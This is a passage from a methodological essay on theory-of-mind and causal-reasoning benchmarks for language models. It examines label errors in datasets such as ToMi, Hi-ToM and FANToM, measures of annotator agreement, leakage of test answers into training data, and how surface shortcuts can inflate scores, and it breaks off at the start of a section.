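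The increase supports the researchers' view that hidden information produces false beliefs. The remaining 30.5% is harder to explain. Bob has little reason to be wrong about Alice's thoughts when he can read them, so many of these cases probably arose because Llama failed to track her thoughts or described them inaccurately. In the Sally-Anne story, anyone who knows the plot can predict Sally's mistake because it follows from her absence. If Bob's mistake comes from an error by the model playing him, the conversation may contain no reason for it. A tested model would then have to predict Llama's errors, which another Llama model may do better than a more perceptive reader.

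### People's reports about themselves

A benchmark about real people can use their own opinions as labels. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) surveyed and interviewed people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and the construction of taller apartment buildings. They began with more than 120 participants and kept 54 after checking the quality of the data. Participants rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and how much reasons such as privacy or fairness mattered to them from 1 to 5. They then repeated both ratings under hypothetical conditions, such as rents falling by 10 to 15% after a city allowed more apartments.

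A chatbot also interviewed each participant. During the interview, it built a network of the person's ideas, with positive or negative links between them. If someone mentioned privacy but didn't connect it with their support for cameras, the chatbot could ask how one affected the other. The network mainly guides the interview, and most labels come directly from the survey.

The 1,386 questions about changes of mind use the participants' own ratings as labels. The tested model reads the interview and predicts how the person responded to a hypothetical condition. Another 356 questions concern the person's beliefs about causes, such as whether they think more reliable technology would increase support for cameras. For these, a language model reads the interview, selects suitable exchanges, writes a question about each and determines the person's answer.

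In that last step, the language model interprets the person's answers to produce the label. In a sample interview, the chatbot asks an opponent of taller buildings whether minimal regulation has a positive or negative effect on support for them, and whether the effect is immediate. The participant replies that any policy takes time to develop and that rushed policies end in disaster. Since the reply doesn't make clear whether the effect is positive or negative, any label based on it would be the model's guess.

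The survey ratings have no such interpreter, but they still don't directly record a mental state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that people may simplify or rationalise when they explain themselves. Opinions also shift over time. When 13 participants answered again two weeks later, they gave the same answers to 84.8% of the questions about what affects what. On the questions about changes of mind, 85.7% of their new ratings were within one point of the old ones on the five-point scale or two points on the ten-point scale. Li and colleagues treat these figures as the upper limit for a model's score.

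They also varied the information that a model received about each person. The results for GPT-4o were:

| Source of the prediction | What affects what | Changes of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| The same person's interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The same person's interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
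| No model: always the most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| No model: the person two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

GPT-4o clearly used what the person had said, since giving it somebody else's interview worked no better than giving it none. But on changes of mind it was only five points more accurate than always guessing the most common answer, although its average error was about half as large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate model on these questions, at 68.6%. The models mainly struggled to recognise that a person's view would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change 49% of the time, and it scored 89% on the direction of change.

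Because models predicted poorly from interviews on another topic, Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic and do not form a consistent picture of the person. This follows only if a person's remarks on surveillance, for example, reveal how they would react to a proposal about housing. Li and colleagues think such remarks often do, because people have stable values that affect many of their opinions. As evidence, they report that for four participants GPT-4o predicted better from an interview on another topic than from no interview. This shows that such interviews contain some useful information. They may still not contain enough for an accurate prediction, in which case even a very perceptive reader would do badly.

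Even an interview on the right topic may leave out evidence the model needs. In the paper's illustration, a participant discusses camera reliability, safety, trust and fairness. The model then has to predict how the participant would react if the authorities kept footage for only two days and looked at it only after a problem. The participant gave a rating of 8 out of 10 and a weight of 4 out of 5 to privacy, but none of the exchanges shown mentions privacy. Li and colleagues kept the survey's hypothetical conditions out of the interviews to avoid giving away the answers, but this also means that nobody checked whether each interview contained enough evidence for those answers.

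Longer excerpts from the interviews hardly changed the accuracy of GPT-4o or the other models tested on changes of mind. The models may have failed to use the extra material, or it may have contained little useful information. An experiment with 23 participants supports the second explanation, because removing the first seven exchanges reduced accuracy much more than replacing all the later ones with talk about the weather.

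The participants' consistency over two weeks does not show how predictable they are to others. A participant may give privacy a 4 every time and never mention it to an interviewer. To measure predictability, researchers could ask other people to read the interviews and predict the ratings. Li and colleagues decided against this because the work is slow and error-prone, and because it would measure "third-party interpretation" instead of the participant's own reasoning. But the tested model also has to interpret the participant as a third party. If careful readers could predict only 65% of the changes of mind, most of the gap between GPT-4o's 63% and the participants' own 86% would be due to information missing from the interviews.

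## Checking that the labels are right

The story of Priya's ticket illustrates three ways a label can go wrong. The program might use the ticket's actual location, "drawer", as the label instead of the location it recorded as Priya's belief, "folder". It might record that Priya was at lunch but print a story in which she stays at her desk. Or the record and the label might both be right, but the story might leave out her lunch.

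A test-maker has to check that the label follows from the hidden record, that the record matches the story, and that a careful reader could work out the label from the visible input alone.

### Recomputing labels from the record

A second programmer can check whether the labels follow from the record by writing separate code to compute the answers and investigating every mismatch. A mismatch shows that at least one program is wrong, but not which. The second programmer should work from the benchmark's written rules rather than the original code, or both programs may contain the same mistake.

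While studying their own model's errors in *Textual Time Travel*, Arodi and Cheung (2021) noticed that some second-order questions in ToMi, the 2019 collection of Sally-Anne stories, had wrong labels. In one story, Liam and Hunter are in a bedroom with a pineapple in a green cupboard. Liam leaves, and Hunter moves the pineapple to a blue pantry. ToMi's label for "Where does Liam think that Hunter searches for the pineapple?" was the pantry, but Liam never saw the move. The story generator's belief-tracking code failed to update beliefs correctly when a character left before the move or entered a different room. Arodi and Cheung fixed the code and regenerated the stories, but did not report how many labels changed.

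Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, ran the original generator and obtained 5,994 items each for training and development. They then removed every item whose label reflected what an all-knowing observer would say instead of what the character believed, a total of 804 training items and 824 development items, or about 14% of the data. They did not know why the generator had produced these items, but the faults that Arodi and Cheung had described a year earlier are a likely explanation.

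The problem persisted after both corrections. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a solver that works from the generators' event logs and ignores the published labels. On 1,998 second-order questions from a released version of ToMi, the solver matched all 550 labels in the group marked as requiring theory of mind, but only 68% of the 1,448 in the group marked as not requiring it. This fits Arodi and Cheung's finding that the generator had misclassified some false-belief questions as true-belief ones. If the solver is right wherever it differs from the labels, a perfect reasoner would score only 77% on the 1,998 questions. On ExploreToM, the solver matched 98.5% of the 3,905 labels for questions about locations.

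Some errors in Hi-ToM's labels can be found without writing a solver, because each of its 600 questions appears twice, once with a request for step-by-step reasoning and once without. You and colleagues found that the two copies had different labels for 138 questions, including 55 of the 120 fourth-order ones. Since the two labels cannot both be right, at least 138 of the 1,200 are wrong, and a model that gives the same answer to both copies can score at most 88.5%. The best score they report on Hi-ToM is 87.6%. If that figure covers both copies, it is within a percentage point of the maximum, although a reader would naturally assume that the system still gets one question in eight wrong.

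### Comparing the record with the story

A second program cannot reveal that the record misdescribes the story, because both programs start from the same record, so somebody has to read the stories. *Perceptions to Beliefs* (2024) describes such a check on a list of who perceives each event in ToMi. The list was generated by SymbolicToM, the belief tracker introduced in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. Some ToMi sentences report a character's opinion, for example that she likes pumpkins. SymbolicToM had recorded everyone in the room as aware of the opinion, although the character had not expressed it. The researchers found this error and one other by reading 50 samples, then corrected every occurrence of both in the dataset.

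A small sample worked because a program repeats its mistakes. Finding rarer errors takes a larger sample. If one record in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, while a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance.

Readers should also do their work before they see the record, since people who are shown a plausible answer tend to find reasons for it. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports a similar procedure for LVBench, a benchmark about long videos. Thirty-four annotators relabelled its 1,549 questions. For each question, an annotator wrote an answer in their own words and cited the stretch of video that supported it. The annotator saw the existing label only after that, and then chose the option that matched their answer, if there was one. The process identified 19 questions as unanswerable. For a belief benchmark, several people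 could separately write down who saw what and what each character believes, and the test-maker could then compare their notes with the hidden record.

### Answering from the story alone

The remaining check is to give people exactly what the tested model receives, plus the option "cannot tell". Without that option, people who don't know have to guess. If half can work out the answer to a two-choice question and the other half guess, about 75% will match the label, and the question will look merely difficult.

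Some benchmark stories omit information that the label depends on. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) assembled questions from nine theory-of-mind benchmarks and dropped 50 of the 1,250 taken from BigToM because their stories left out a later event needed to determine the label.

Other stories leave out a detail that affects how people answer. In a ToMi story that *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* examines, Ethan and Oliver are in the front yard, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver moves the object to another container. According to the label, Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. In a study with 20 people, 80% of answers matched this label when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry. A pantry is usually in or near a kitchen, so readers probably assumed that Ethan saw the apple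 arrive. ToMi's generator picks nouns at random, without accounting for their effect on the answer. To make the locations clear, the researchers added a sentence naming the container's room after each sentence that gives an object's location or move.

In the same paper, GPT-3.5 scored 1% or less on two sets of altered ToMi stories because it kept replying that the text did not contain the information. The stories do determine the answers under ToMi's conventions, so the test-maker can defend marking these replies wrong. But the score doesn't show that GPT-3.5 inferred the characters' beliefs incorrectly. If careful people also answer "cannot tell", the test-maker should change the label or state the convention in the prompt.

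### Nina and Elena

*FANToM* (2023) contains 256 conversations in which characters come and go, so each hears only part of what is said. In one, Collin describes his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is present, and then Elena leaves. Later Nina enters and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The question is what Collin believes Nina knows about the tradition. According to the label, he believes she is unaware of it, because she was absent when he described it. A recent model answered that he believes she knows about it, because he seems to have mistaken her for Elena.

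The label follows correctly from a record of who was present. But that record has no entry for whom Collin thinks he is talking to, and the conversation fits at least three different accounts:

- The writer put the wrong name in Collin's greeting. He knows that he is talking to Nina, and the label is right.
- The writer put the wrong name on the person who came in. Elena has returned, and she has already heard about the tradition.
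- Collin has mistaken Nina for Elena.

If Collin is mistaken, the question is ambiguous. He believes that the woman in front of him has heard about the tradition, and that woman is Nina. But if somebody asked him, "Does Nina know about it?", he might say no, because he doesn't know that Nina is there.

The model's answer may therefore result from a different interpretation of who is in the conversation, rather than a failure to track what each person heard. That doesn't make the answer correct, and many wrong answers can't be explained this way. In another FANToM conversation, Josue talks about volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador before Nathaniel arrives. Nothing in the text suggests that Nathaniel heard this, so a model that answers that he did has made a mistake.

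Researchers can tell such cases apart by examining the model's reasoning as well as its answer, or by first establishing which view of the participants the model has adopted and then scoring whether it applied that view consistently. Both methods can help to diagnose errors, but neither is a safe basis for awarding marks. A model can give a sensible explanation for an answer it reached in some other way, and it can also apply a careless reading consistently.

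Repairing the item is easier. If the name in the greeting was a mistake, the test-maker can correct it. If the test-maker meant Collin to mistake the woman for someone else, the record should include his mistake, and the question could be whether Collin thinks the woman he is greeting has heard about the tradition.

### Agreement corrected for chance

When several people label the same items, researchers usually report how often they agree. This percentage can mislead, because two people who both say "yes" most of the time will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

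*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the annotators agreed, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each annotator had given the same number of yeses and noes but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose that two annotators agree on 90% of items and that each says "yes" to 80%. By chance, both would say "yes" to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the items and "no" to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so *p*ₑ is 0.68. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. The same 90% agreement can mean very different things:

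| Each annotator says "yes" to | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa at 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 95% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

In the last row, the two annotators each say "no" to five items in a hundred, but never to the same item. If "no" means that a label is wrong, they agree on no errors.

A high kappa shows only that annotators apply the same standard. Two readers who both place Ethan's apple in the pantry agree perfectly, but their answer contradicts the record. Annotators may also agree because they followed the same misleading instruction or share a cultural assumption about how people behave. *OpenToM* (2024) reports that three people independently answered 500 questions about 100 stories, and takes their agreement as a sign that the questions involve little subjectivity. The agreement is fair evidence of that, but the answers must be compared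 with the stories to establish whether they are right.

Which items the annotators see also matters. Chung and colleagues had three people label 249 questions without seeing the benchmarks' answers. There was no majority on 30 questions, and on the other 219 the majority always matched the benchmark. However, these were all questions that a model had earlier answered "correctly" according to those same labels. Wrong labels are more likely among the questions that a capable model appears to get wrong, and the experiment had 1,554 of those.

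### How wrong labels distort scores

Suppose that a benchmark's questions have two possible answers and that a share *e* of its labels is wrong at random. A model that is truly right on a share *a* of the questions will on average score

*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reasoner scores 95%. A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86%, where the second term is the share of answers that are wrong but marked correct because the label is wrong too. The true gap of ten points shrinks to nine, but the better model still scores higher on average.

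Label errors do more harm when they all favor the same wrong answer than when they are random. Suppose a test has 50 true-belief and 50 false-belief questions. A model that ignores beliefs and always reports where the object really is scores 50%. If ten labels are wrong at random, the model gains about as many marks as it loses and still scores about 50%. If all ten are false-belief questions wrongly labeled with the real location, it scores 60%. A perfect reasoner scores 90% in both cases. ToMi's errors followed the second pattern, so they raised the scores of models that made the mistake the test was designed to catch.

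Neither Arodi and Cheung nor Sap and colleagues scored the same models on the old and new labels, so the size of the effect on published ToMi results is unknown. Corrections in other fields have had mixed effects. On LVBench, the new labels raised accuracy in every condition, but the gap between models that saw the video and models that did not remained. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting a benchmark in which systems turn questions into database queries raised some systems' scores, lowered others' and changed the ranking. For the system that gained most, 12 answers changed from wrong to right when only the reference query was corrected, and 11 of them matched the corrected reference.

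### Language models as auditors

Checking labels by hand is slow, and some benchmarks have tens of thousands of them, so test-makers increasingly use language models to look for errors. A common method is to examine the questions on which a strong model disagrees with the label. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark about long documents, started with questions that one system had answered confidently but, according to the labels, incorrectly. This makes the search efficient because label errors are concentrated in such questions.

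But the method misses every wrong label that matches the model's answer. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that they don't know its overall error rate, because they did not check a random sample. The method also favours the model used to choose which labels to review. Correcting a label that the model disagreed with can turn its answer from wrong to right, but the model keeps the credit for wrong answers that match wrong labels, because those labels are never reviewed.

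*CogToM* (2026) used both human annotators and a model to check its labels. Graduate students answered the questions and flagged any that seemed faulty. An expert then reviewed the flagged questions, along with any on which the students' answers differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and revised or discarded them. This gives a person the final say over disputed questions, but an error shared by the students and GPT-5.1 would not by itself trigger a review. The expert might also discard questions just because GPT-5.1 disagreed with the students, when a benchmark should keep questions that people find clear and a model gets wrong.

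Using several models to check labels helps only if they make different mistakes. If two auditors each miss 10% of wrong labels, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but the full 10% do when they miss the same ones. The models that audited MovieGraph-ToM rejected many proposals, but the rejections don't measure how many errors all of them accepted.

Test-makers can check a model used as a judge by comparing its verdicts with human ones on a sample. For OmniToM, Bawatneh and colleagues compared several candidate judges for matching belief lists. GPT-5 agreed with human decisions 87.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76, and Llama 3.3 70B agreed 75.9% of the time. When Llama replaced GPT-5 as the judge, the tested models' scores rose by 14 to 19 points, but only two models swapped places in the ranking. A judge can therefore rank models adequately even if its scores are an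 unreliable measure of how well they perform.

The direction of annotators' disagreements matters as much as their number. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) first used a language model as one of two annotators, then replaced it with a person because the model applied the five-level scale in a systematically different way. Kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.54, and the main finding stayed the same. The two people used the scale more alike than the person and the model had, which does not prove that the model was wrong. But a consistent difference like the model's would have shifted results in one direction instead of averaging out.

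The risks add up when one family of models writes the items, checks them and takes the test. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DynToM, a benchmark for which GPT-4-Turbo invented characters' changing beliefs, emotions and intentions, then wrote dialogues to fit them. People checked the material by rating qualities such as plausibility and clarity. Ten other people later answered a sample of 23,430 questions, and their answers matched the labels only 77.7% of the time. Either many questions were hard, people often read carelessly, or the dialogues often failed to convey what GPT-4-Turbo had planned.

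On questions about what a character does in a scene, GPT-4o scored 95.1%, Llama 3.1 70B 91.8%, GPT-4-Turbo 80.5% and people 76.7%. The models' lead over people fits better with habits that many language models share, or with inattentive human answers, since the human scores varied widely, than with an advantage from belonging to the same family as the writer, GPT-4-Turbo. Llama comes from a different company and still outscored GPT-4-Turbo. Xiao and colleagues' figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. It would help to ask people who disagreed with a label to point to their evidence in the dialogue.

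Having a second family of models write a parallel set of items, as Gandhi and colleagues did for BigToM, would not reveal errors that both families make. To find those, the test-maker needs to draw a random sample of items before any model has answered, and have people label it without seeing the existing labels. The test-maker can also use these new labels to estimate the benchmark's error rate and count how many of the errors a model auditor missed.

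## Keeping the answers out of the model's reach

Arodi and Cheung could find the wrong labels in ToMi because anyone can download the dataset. Web crawlers that collect training data for language models can download it too. Test-makers have to keep the answers from a model during both training and testing, and every safeguard leaves some way for the answers to reach it.

### Labels in files and prompts

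Answers can reach the model most directly through the test files. Bawatneh and colleagues released OmniToM as a single file in which each record contains a story and its characters' labelled beliefs. A tester who sends the model the whole record instead of just the story gives it the answers. Other leaks are harder to notice, such as a file name that includes "false_belief" or a correct option that always comes first. Removing annotations, as Wei and colleagues did for MovieGraph-ToM, fixes only the leaks that the test-maker knows about.

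A tester can look for other leaks by running a simple program that is given everything except the story. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) recommends a similar check for collections of brain scans, in which the source of a scan can give away its label. A program that read only the file headers would have exposed this problem in minutes. For belief stories, the program could use file names, item numbers and the order of the options. If it does better than chance, something other than the story is revealing the answers.

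Agents that can search the web or read files may also find the answers during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) treats this exposure as a property of the individual test run, so a benchmark's makers cannot guarantee that somebody else's run is free of it. The tester has to isolate the agent and report how. *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, keeps its answers in encrypted files and decrypts them only in memory. This makes the answers harder to find on the tester's machine, but doesn't help if somebody has posted them online.

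### Published questions

*UserHarness* (2026) notes that ToMi, Hi-ToM, BigToM, MuMA-ToM and MMToM-QA are all public. Test questions kept private as a safeguard can still leak when people use them. *TRUCE* (2024) warns that researchers may expose a test set by running it on a company's model, because the company can use what they send for further training.

Publishing a model's reasoning can also expose the questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) used a benchmark with restricted access and avoided storing its questions. A scan of the files before release still found 5,669 matches with the question text, because the models had restated the questions while reasoning. In a belief benchmark, such reasoning would reveal much of the story and often the answer.

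Test-makers who publish their items can include a canary, a unique string of characters that lets developers find the items in training data and remove them. The canary works only if developers cooperate and nobody copies the items without it. *Excess Separability* (2026) also recommends holding back a randomly chosen share of the items, called a matched twin. If a model later does clearly better on the published items than on the twin, it has probably seen the published ones.

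### Published generators

A program that writes new stories for every test prevents a model from recalling the items. For example, the generator in *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (2025) can produce any number of stories from a plan of connected places and required movements. But the stories all share patterns that come from the program, and a model can learn these from earlier stories. CLadder carries the same risk because its questions come from templates.

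Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a small Qwen model on 900 Hi-ToM questions about beliefs up to the third order, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score rose from 66% to 73% on first-order questions, and from 34% to 94% on fourth-order questions, which it had never trained on. More deeply nested beliefs should be harder to work out, so Sarangi and Salam conclude that the model had picked up patterns in the templates. On OpenToM, which has a different style of story, its score rose from 59% to 60%.

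Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified one such pattern. When asked "Where does Charlotte think Jack thinks Hannah thinks the carrot is?", a model can ignore Jack and Hannah and name the place where the carrot was when Charlotte left. This rule gives the labelled answer to 95% of Hi-ToM's questions. (No fixed rule could score that high on the public file, because some of its labels conflict, so they presumably used one copy of each question or a different version.) The rule would work just as well on new stories generated from the same templates.

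Training on one generated benchmark can lower scores on another. After Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on ExploreToM, its accuracy there rose from 50% to more than 93%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 39% to below 33%. Sclar and colleagues had seen Hi-ToM scores rise after similar training, so the effect on other benchmarks seems to depend on the model and the training method.

A matched twin would not reveal this kind of learning, because a model that has learned the generator's patterns does equally well on both halves. To detect it, the test-maker needs stories from a second generator, written independently and preferably kept private.

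### News from after the training cutoff

Some test-makers use real material that is too recent for the model to have seen. For CausalProbe-2024, Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, collected BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. GPT-3.5 turned them into questions about causes and effects. The four models they tested had training data that ended between September 2021 and August 2023. The researchers compared the results with those on three earlier benchmarks:

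| Benchmark | Source text | LLaMA 2 7B | LLaMA 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 75% | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 68% | 78% | 81% | 86% |
| CausalNet | Generated by ChatGPT | 67% | 86% | 90% | 93% |
| CausalProbe, easy | Early 2024 | 62% | 72% | 73% | 76% |
| CausalProbe, hard | Early 2024 | 57% | 65% | 67% | 69% |

Chi and colleagues attribute the lower scores on CausalProbe mainly to its freshness, and conclude that the models mostly repeat causal knowledge from their training. But the benchmarks also differ in format and difficulty. CausalProbe's easy and hard questions come from the same articles, yet Claude scored seven points lower on the hard ones. Three of the four models also did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, whose source text is older. The results fit the researchers' explanation, but harder questions or more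 wrong labels in CausalProbe could also explain them.

The publication dates are good evidence that the models were not trained on these articles, but the researchers acknowledge that the training data may have included similar events. The questions are now on GitHub, and newer models may have been trained on both the questions and the articles.

As a further check, Chi and colleagues used a method from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023). The method averages the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to the least likely words in a text. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data. CausalProbe had higher averages than the older benchmarks, which Chi and colleagues took as a sign of freshness. By the method's logic, this result suggests instead that CausalProbe was more familiar to the models.

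That doesn't show that the models were trained on it, because length and style also affect how predictable a text is. The method is also unreliable. Given one text that a model was trained on and one that it wasn't, the method ranks them correctly about 72% of the time. That figure comes from comparing old Wikipedia pages with new ones, which also differ in other ways. *Excess Separability* reports that such methods do little better than chance when the two sets of texts are otherwise comparable.

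### Probing for memory of a causal graph

Expert causal graphs of real systems usually appear in published papers, so a model may have memorized them. In *DMCD*, KaPatel, Nikiforova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 draft causal graphs from variable names and descriptions, then revised the drafts using statistical tests. They used several probes to check whether the model had memorized the published graphs.

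The researchers asked the model to complete a distinctive sentence from each benchmark's paper, and it produced a wrong ending every time. They also showed it the variables and asked which paper had published a causal graph for them, and it either failed to identify the paper or named the wrong one.

The other probes replaced meaningful variable names with neutral ones. For a simulated chemical plant, the researchers removed descriptions such as "Reactor Temperature" and left only labels such as X1 and X2. The F1 score for the proposed arrows fell from 0.21 to 0.07. For data from weather stations, they used neutral names but kept reworded descriptions, and the score rose from 0.75 to 0.79.

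KaPatel and colleagues conclude that the system works from what the variables mean and that there is no evidence of memorised graphs. Their reading is reasonable, but these probes can't prove that the model had never seen the graphs. Most people know that smoking causes cancer without remembering where they read it, and a model might know how a reactor works without being able to name the paper. Removing the descriptions takes away cues for memory as well as material for reasoning, since a label like "X1" doesn't indicate which graph to recall. Rewording is a better probe because it keeps the meaning, but a model that had learned the graph's content, and not just its wording, would still do well.

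*CleanScore* (2026) shows how much a probe based on wording can miss. In an experiment with a small model and ARC, a benchmark of science questions, its audit did not detect a leak that raised the score by 49 points. The audit measures only the advantage that rephrasing the questions removes.

Kumar and colleagues tested for memorisation directly by asking their 12 models to list the variables in each of the six expert graphs, given only the source and a description of the subject. They flagged any model that recalled more than 85% of a graph's variables. Five models were flagged, all on the same seven-variable medical graph, and one of them then reproduced its arrows with a single error. With this threshold, a model could remember a third of the 186-variable graph without being flagged. The researchers accept that their audit can neither prove memorisation nor rule out familiarity with the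 other graphs.

### Characters in famous novels

As with famous films, a model may already have read why the characters in a famous novel behave as they do. *The Essence of Contextual Understanding in Theory of Mind* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,035 questions about what characters in classic novels believe, intend, feel and want. GPT-4o and human annotators created the questions and answers from notes that readers posted on reading apps.

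The researchers gave 150 of the multiple-choice questions to eight people with or studying for doctorates. One person who had read the book and one who hadn't answered each question, first with a minimal passage and then with about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the surrounding plot. The researchers also looked separately at 104 indirect questions, whose answers the passage doesn't state:

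| | All, minimal passage | All, longer passage | Indirect, minimal passage | Indirect, longer passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59% | 62% | 55% | 61% |
| People who had not | 41% | 49% | 34% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 42% | 45% | 38% |
| o1 | 51% | 43% | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 49% | 50% | 40% |

Knowing the book clearly helped people, and so did longer passages, but the models' scores on the full set of questions hardly changed with passage length. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models may be bad at connecting distant parts of a text, or that they may answer largely from memory of the books and reviews, in which case a longer passage adds little. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In 76 of 100 reasoning samples, DeepSeek-R1 began by recalling the character's background or earlier events, so it was at least drawing on memory.

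Test-takers on this benchmark are meant to use their knowledge of the whole book, so remembering the plot is allowed. But a model that remembers a critic's explanation of why Mrs Bennet is upset doesn't have to infer it from the plot. The notes behind the labels were also public, so a model may have been trained on the interpretation that counts as correct. Comparing readers with non-readers shows how much knowing the book helps people, but nobody can make the same comparison for GPT-4o, because there is no version trained without *Pride and Prejudice* to test.

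Changing the characters' names would not help much if the model recognises the plot, so new fiction is safer. *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models play fictional characters, uses 40 stories, half of which are short stories that magazines published in 2026. Like news articles, such stories are safe only until they enter training data, and each new set needs new labels.

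### Private labels and outside inspection

Private test sets protect against some of these leaks, but they also keep outsiders from finding and correcting wrong labels. Researchers found the faults in ToMi and Hi-ToM by examining public files. If those benchmarks had been private, their makers might still be reporting scores based on wrong answers.

*M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark on grammar and translation, keeps its scored items secret but publishes its method and 10 to 20 sample grammar items per language. It argues that readers can trust the scores without seeing the items because its panel of judges was checked against professional annotators. That check is better evidence about the judges than about whether each item is sound. The published samples can't settle whether the scored items are sound, because they are few and not drawn from those items.

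*QuArch* combines the two approaches. Researchers who accept its terms can inspect most of the questions, but they must also submit their model for testing on a private set before it can appear on the leaderboard. A model that has memorised the accessible questions should do worse on the private ones. *TRUCE* proposes letting an independent auditor check the quality of a private benchmark. This would help only if the auditor could also get mistakes corrected.

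Most of the belief benchmarks described so far are public, so the models may have seen the answers before they were scored. If a benchmark has a story generator, the test-maker can publish the rules for updating beliefs and a large sample of labelled stories for others to check, while keeping the current test stories and some of the plot templates private. When a new set replaces the test stories, the test-maker can release the old ones with their labels, so that anyone who finds a mistake can recompute the scores.

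## Testing whether the answers can be reached without the inference

A model may not need to infer an answer even if the answer is well hidden. It may use a shortcut instead, such as always naming the first place in a story. To find shortcuts, a test-maker can try to reach the right answers without making the inference. Researchers have four common ways of doing this:

- **Train a simple program on surface features**, such as the order of the places in the story. If it does well on questions it hasn't seen, the features predict the labels.
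- **Delete something the inference needs**, such as Priya's lunch in the story about the train ticket. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
- **Change the wording but keep the structure**, for example by turning the ticket into a passport. Accuracy should stay the same.
- **Move to a similar benchmark** by a different maker. A model that relies on quirks of the original benchmark should do worse on the new one.

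Researchers have tried all four on CLadder, the benchmark of yes/no causal questions with computed answers. The results look damaging, but most have more than one possible explanation.

### Predicting CLadder's answers from surface features

Clarke and colleagues generated 9,866 new CLadder questions and reduced each to a few dozen features. These include the question's length, its first, second and last probabilities, whether the first is larger than the second, and whether words such as "increase" or "less likely" appear. None of the features includes the causal graph or what the variables mean. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on these features. It correctly answered 87% of the questions that were not in its training data.

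Many questions about the average effect of a treatment require little more than comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". In the cough syrup example, suppose the text starts with the recovery rates of mildly ill patients, 70% with the syrup and 80% without it. Comparing these numbers gives the correct answer, "no", without considering how many patients were severely ill. To defeat this shortcut, a test-maker would need questions where the first comparison gives the wrong answer, such as one where the syrup harms mildly ill patients but helps a much larger group of severely ill patients.

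The forest did much better on some kinds of question than on others:

| Kind of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5, with reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of a treatment | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on the people who were treated | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Whether one of two causes of a common effect influences the other | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals in a world without chance | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
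| All ten kinds | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The forest's success shows that CLadder contains usable patterns, but not that language models use them. The forest learned from thousands of labelled CLadder questions, whereas the GPT models received none during the test. Clarke and colleagues think the GPT models may have trained on CLadder earlier, since copies of its data are all over the internet. They also trained four open models on CLadder. These scored between 52% and 64% before training, and all passed 80% after 2,000 labelled examples and 94% after 16,000. The researchers conclude that learned surface patterns are the most likely explanation for current models' high scores.

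Two rows of the table fit this explanation poorly. The labels for questions about two causes of a common effect depend only on the question's wording, so a model that had learned CLadder's patterns should do best on these questions, but GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% of them right. On the counterfactual questions, the forest did no better than chance, while both GPT models scored above 93%. The GPT models may have been using another pattern that the forest didn't detect.

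In CLadder's "easy" version, each story's effects usually point in the same direction, so recognising the story is often enough to predict the answer. The "hard" version reverses those directions. GPT-5.5 scored 94% on both, so memorising the usual directions cannot explain its scores.

Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues had earlier judged CLadder more favourably. They searched a range of reasoning benchmarks for linguistic features that predict the answers, and found CLadder among the least vulnerable. The choice of features may explain the difference, because a comparison between two probabilities is not a linguistic feature. The choice also mattered in Clarke and colleagues' own tests, where the forest's accuracy dropped to 76% when they replaced their hand-picked features with an automatic numerical summary of the text, plus the probabilities. If a simple program fails to predict the labels,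 that rules out only the patterns the program could detect.

### Deleting the graph and the numbers

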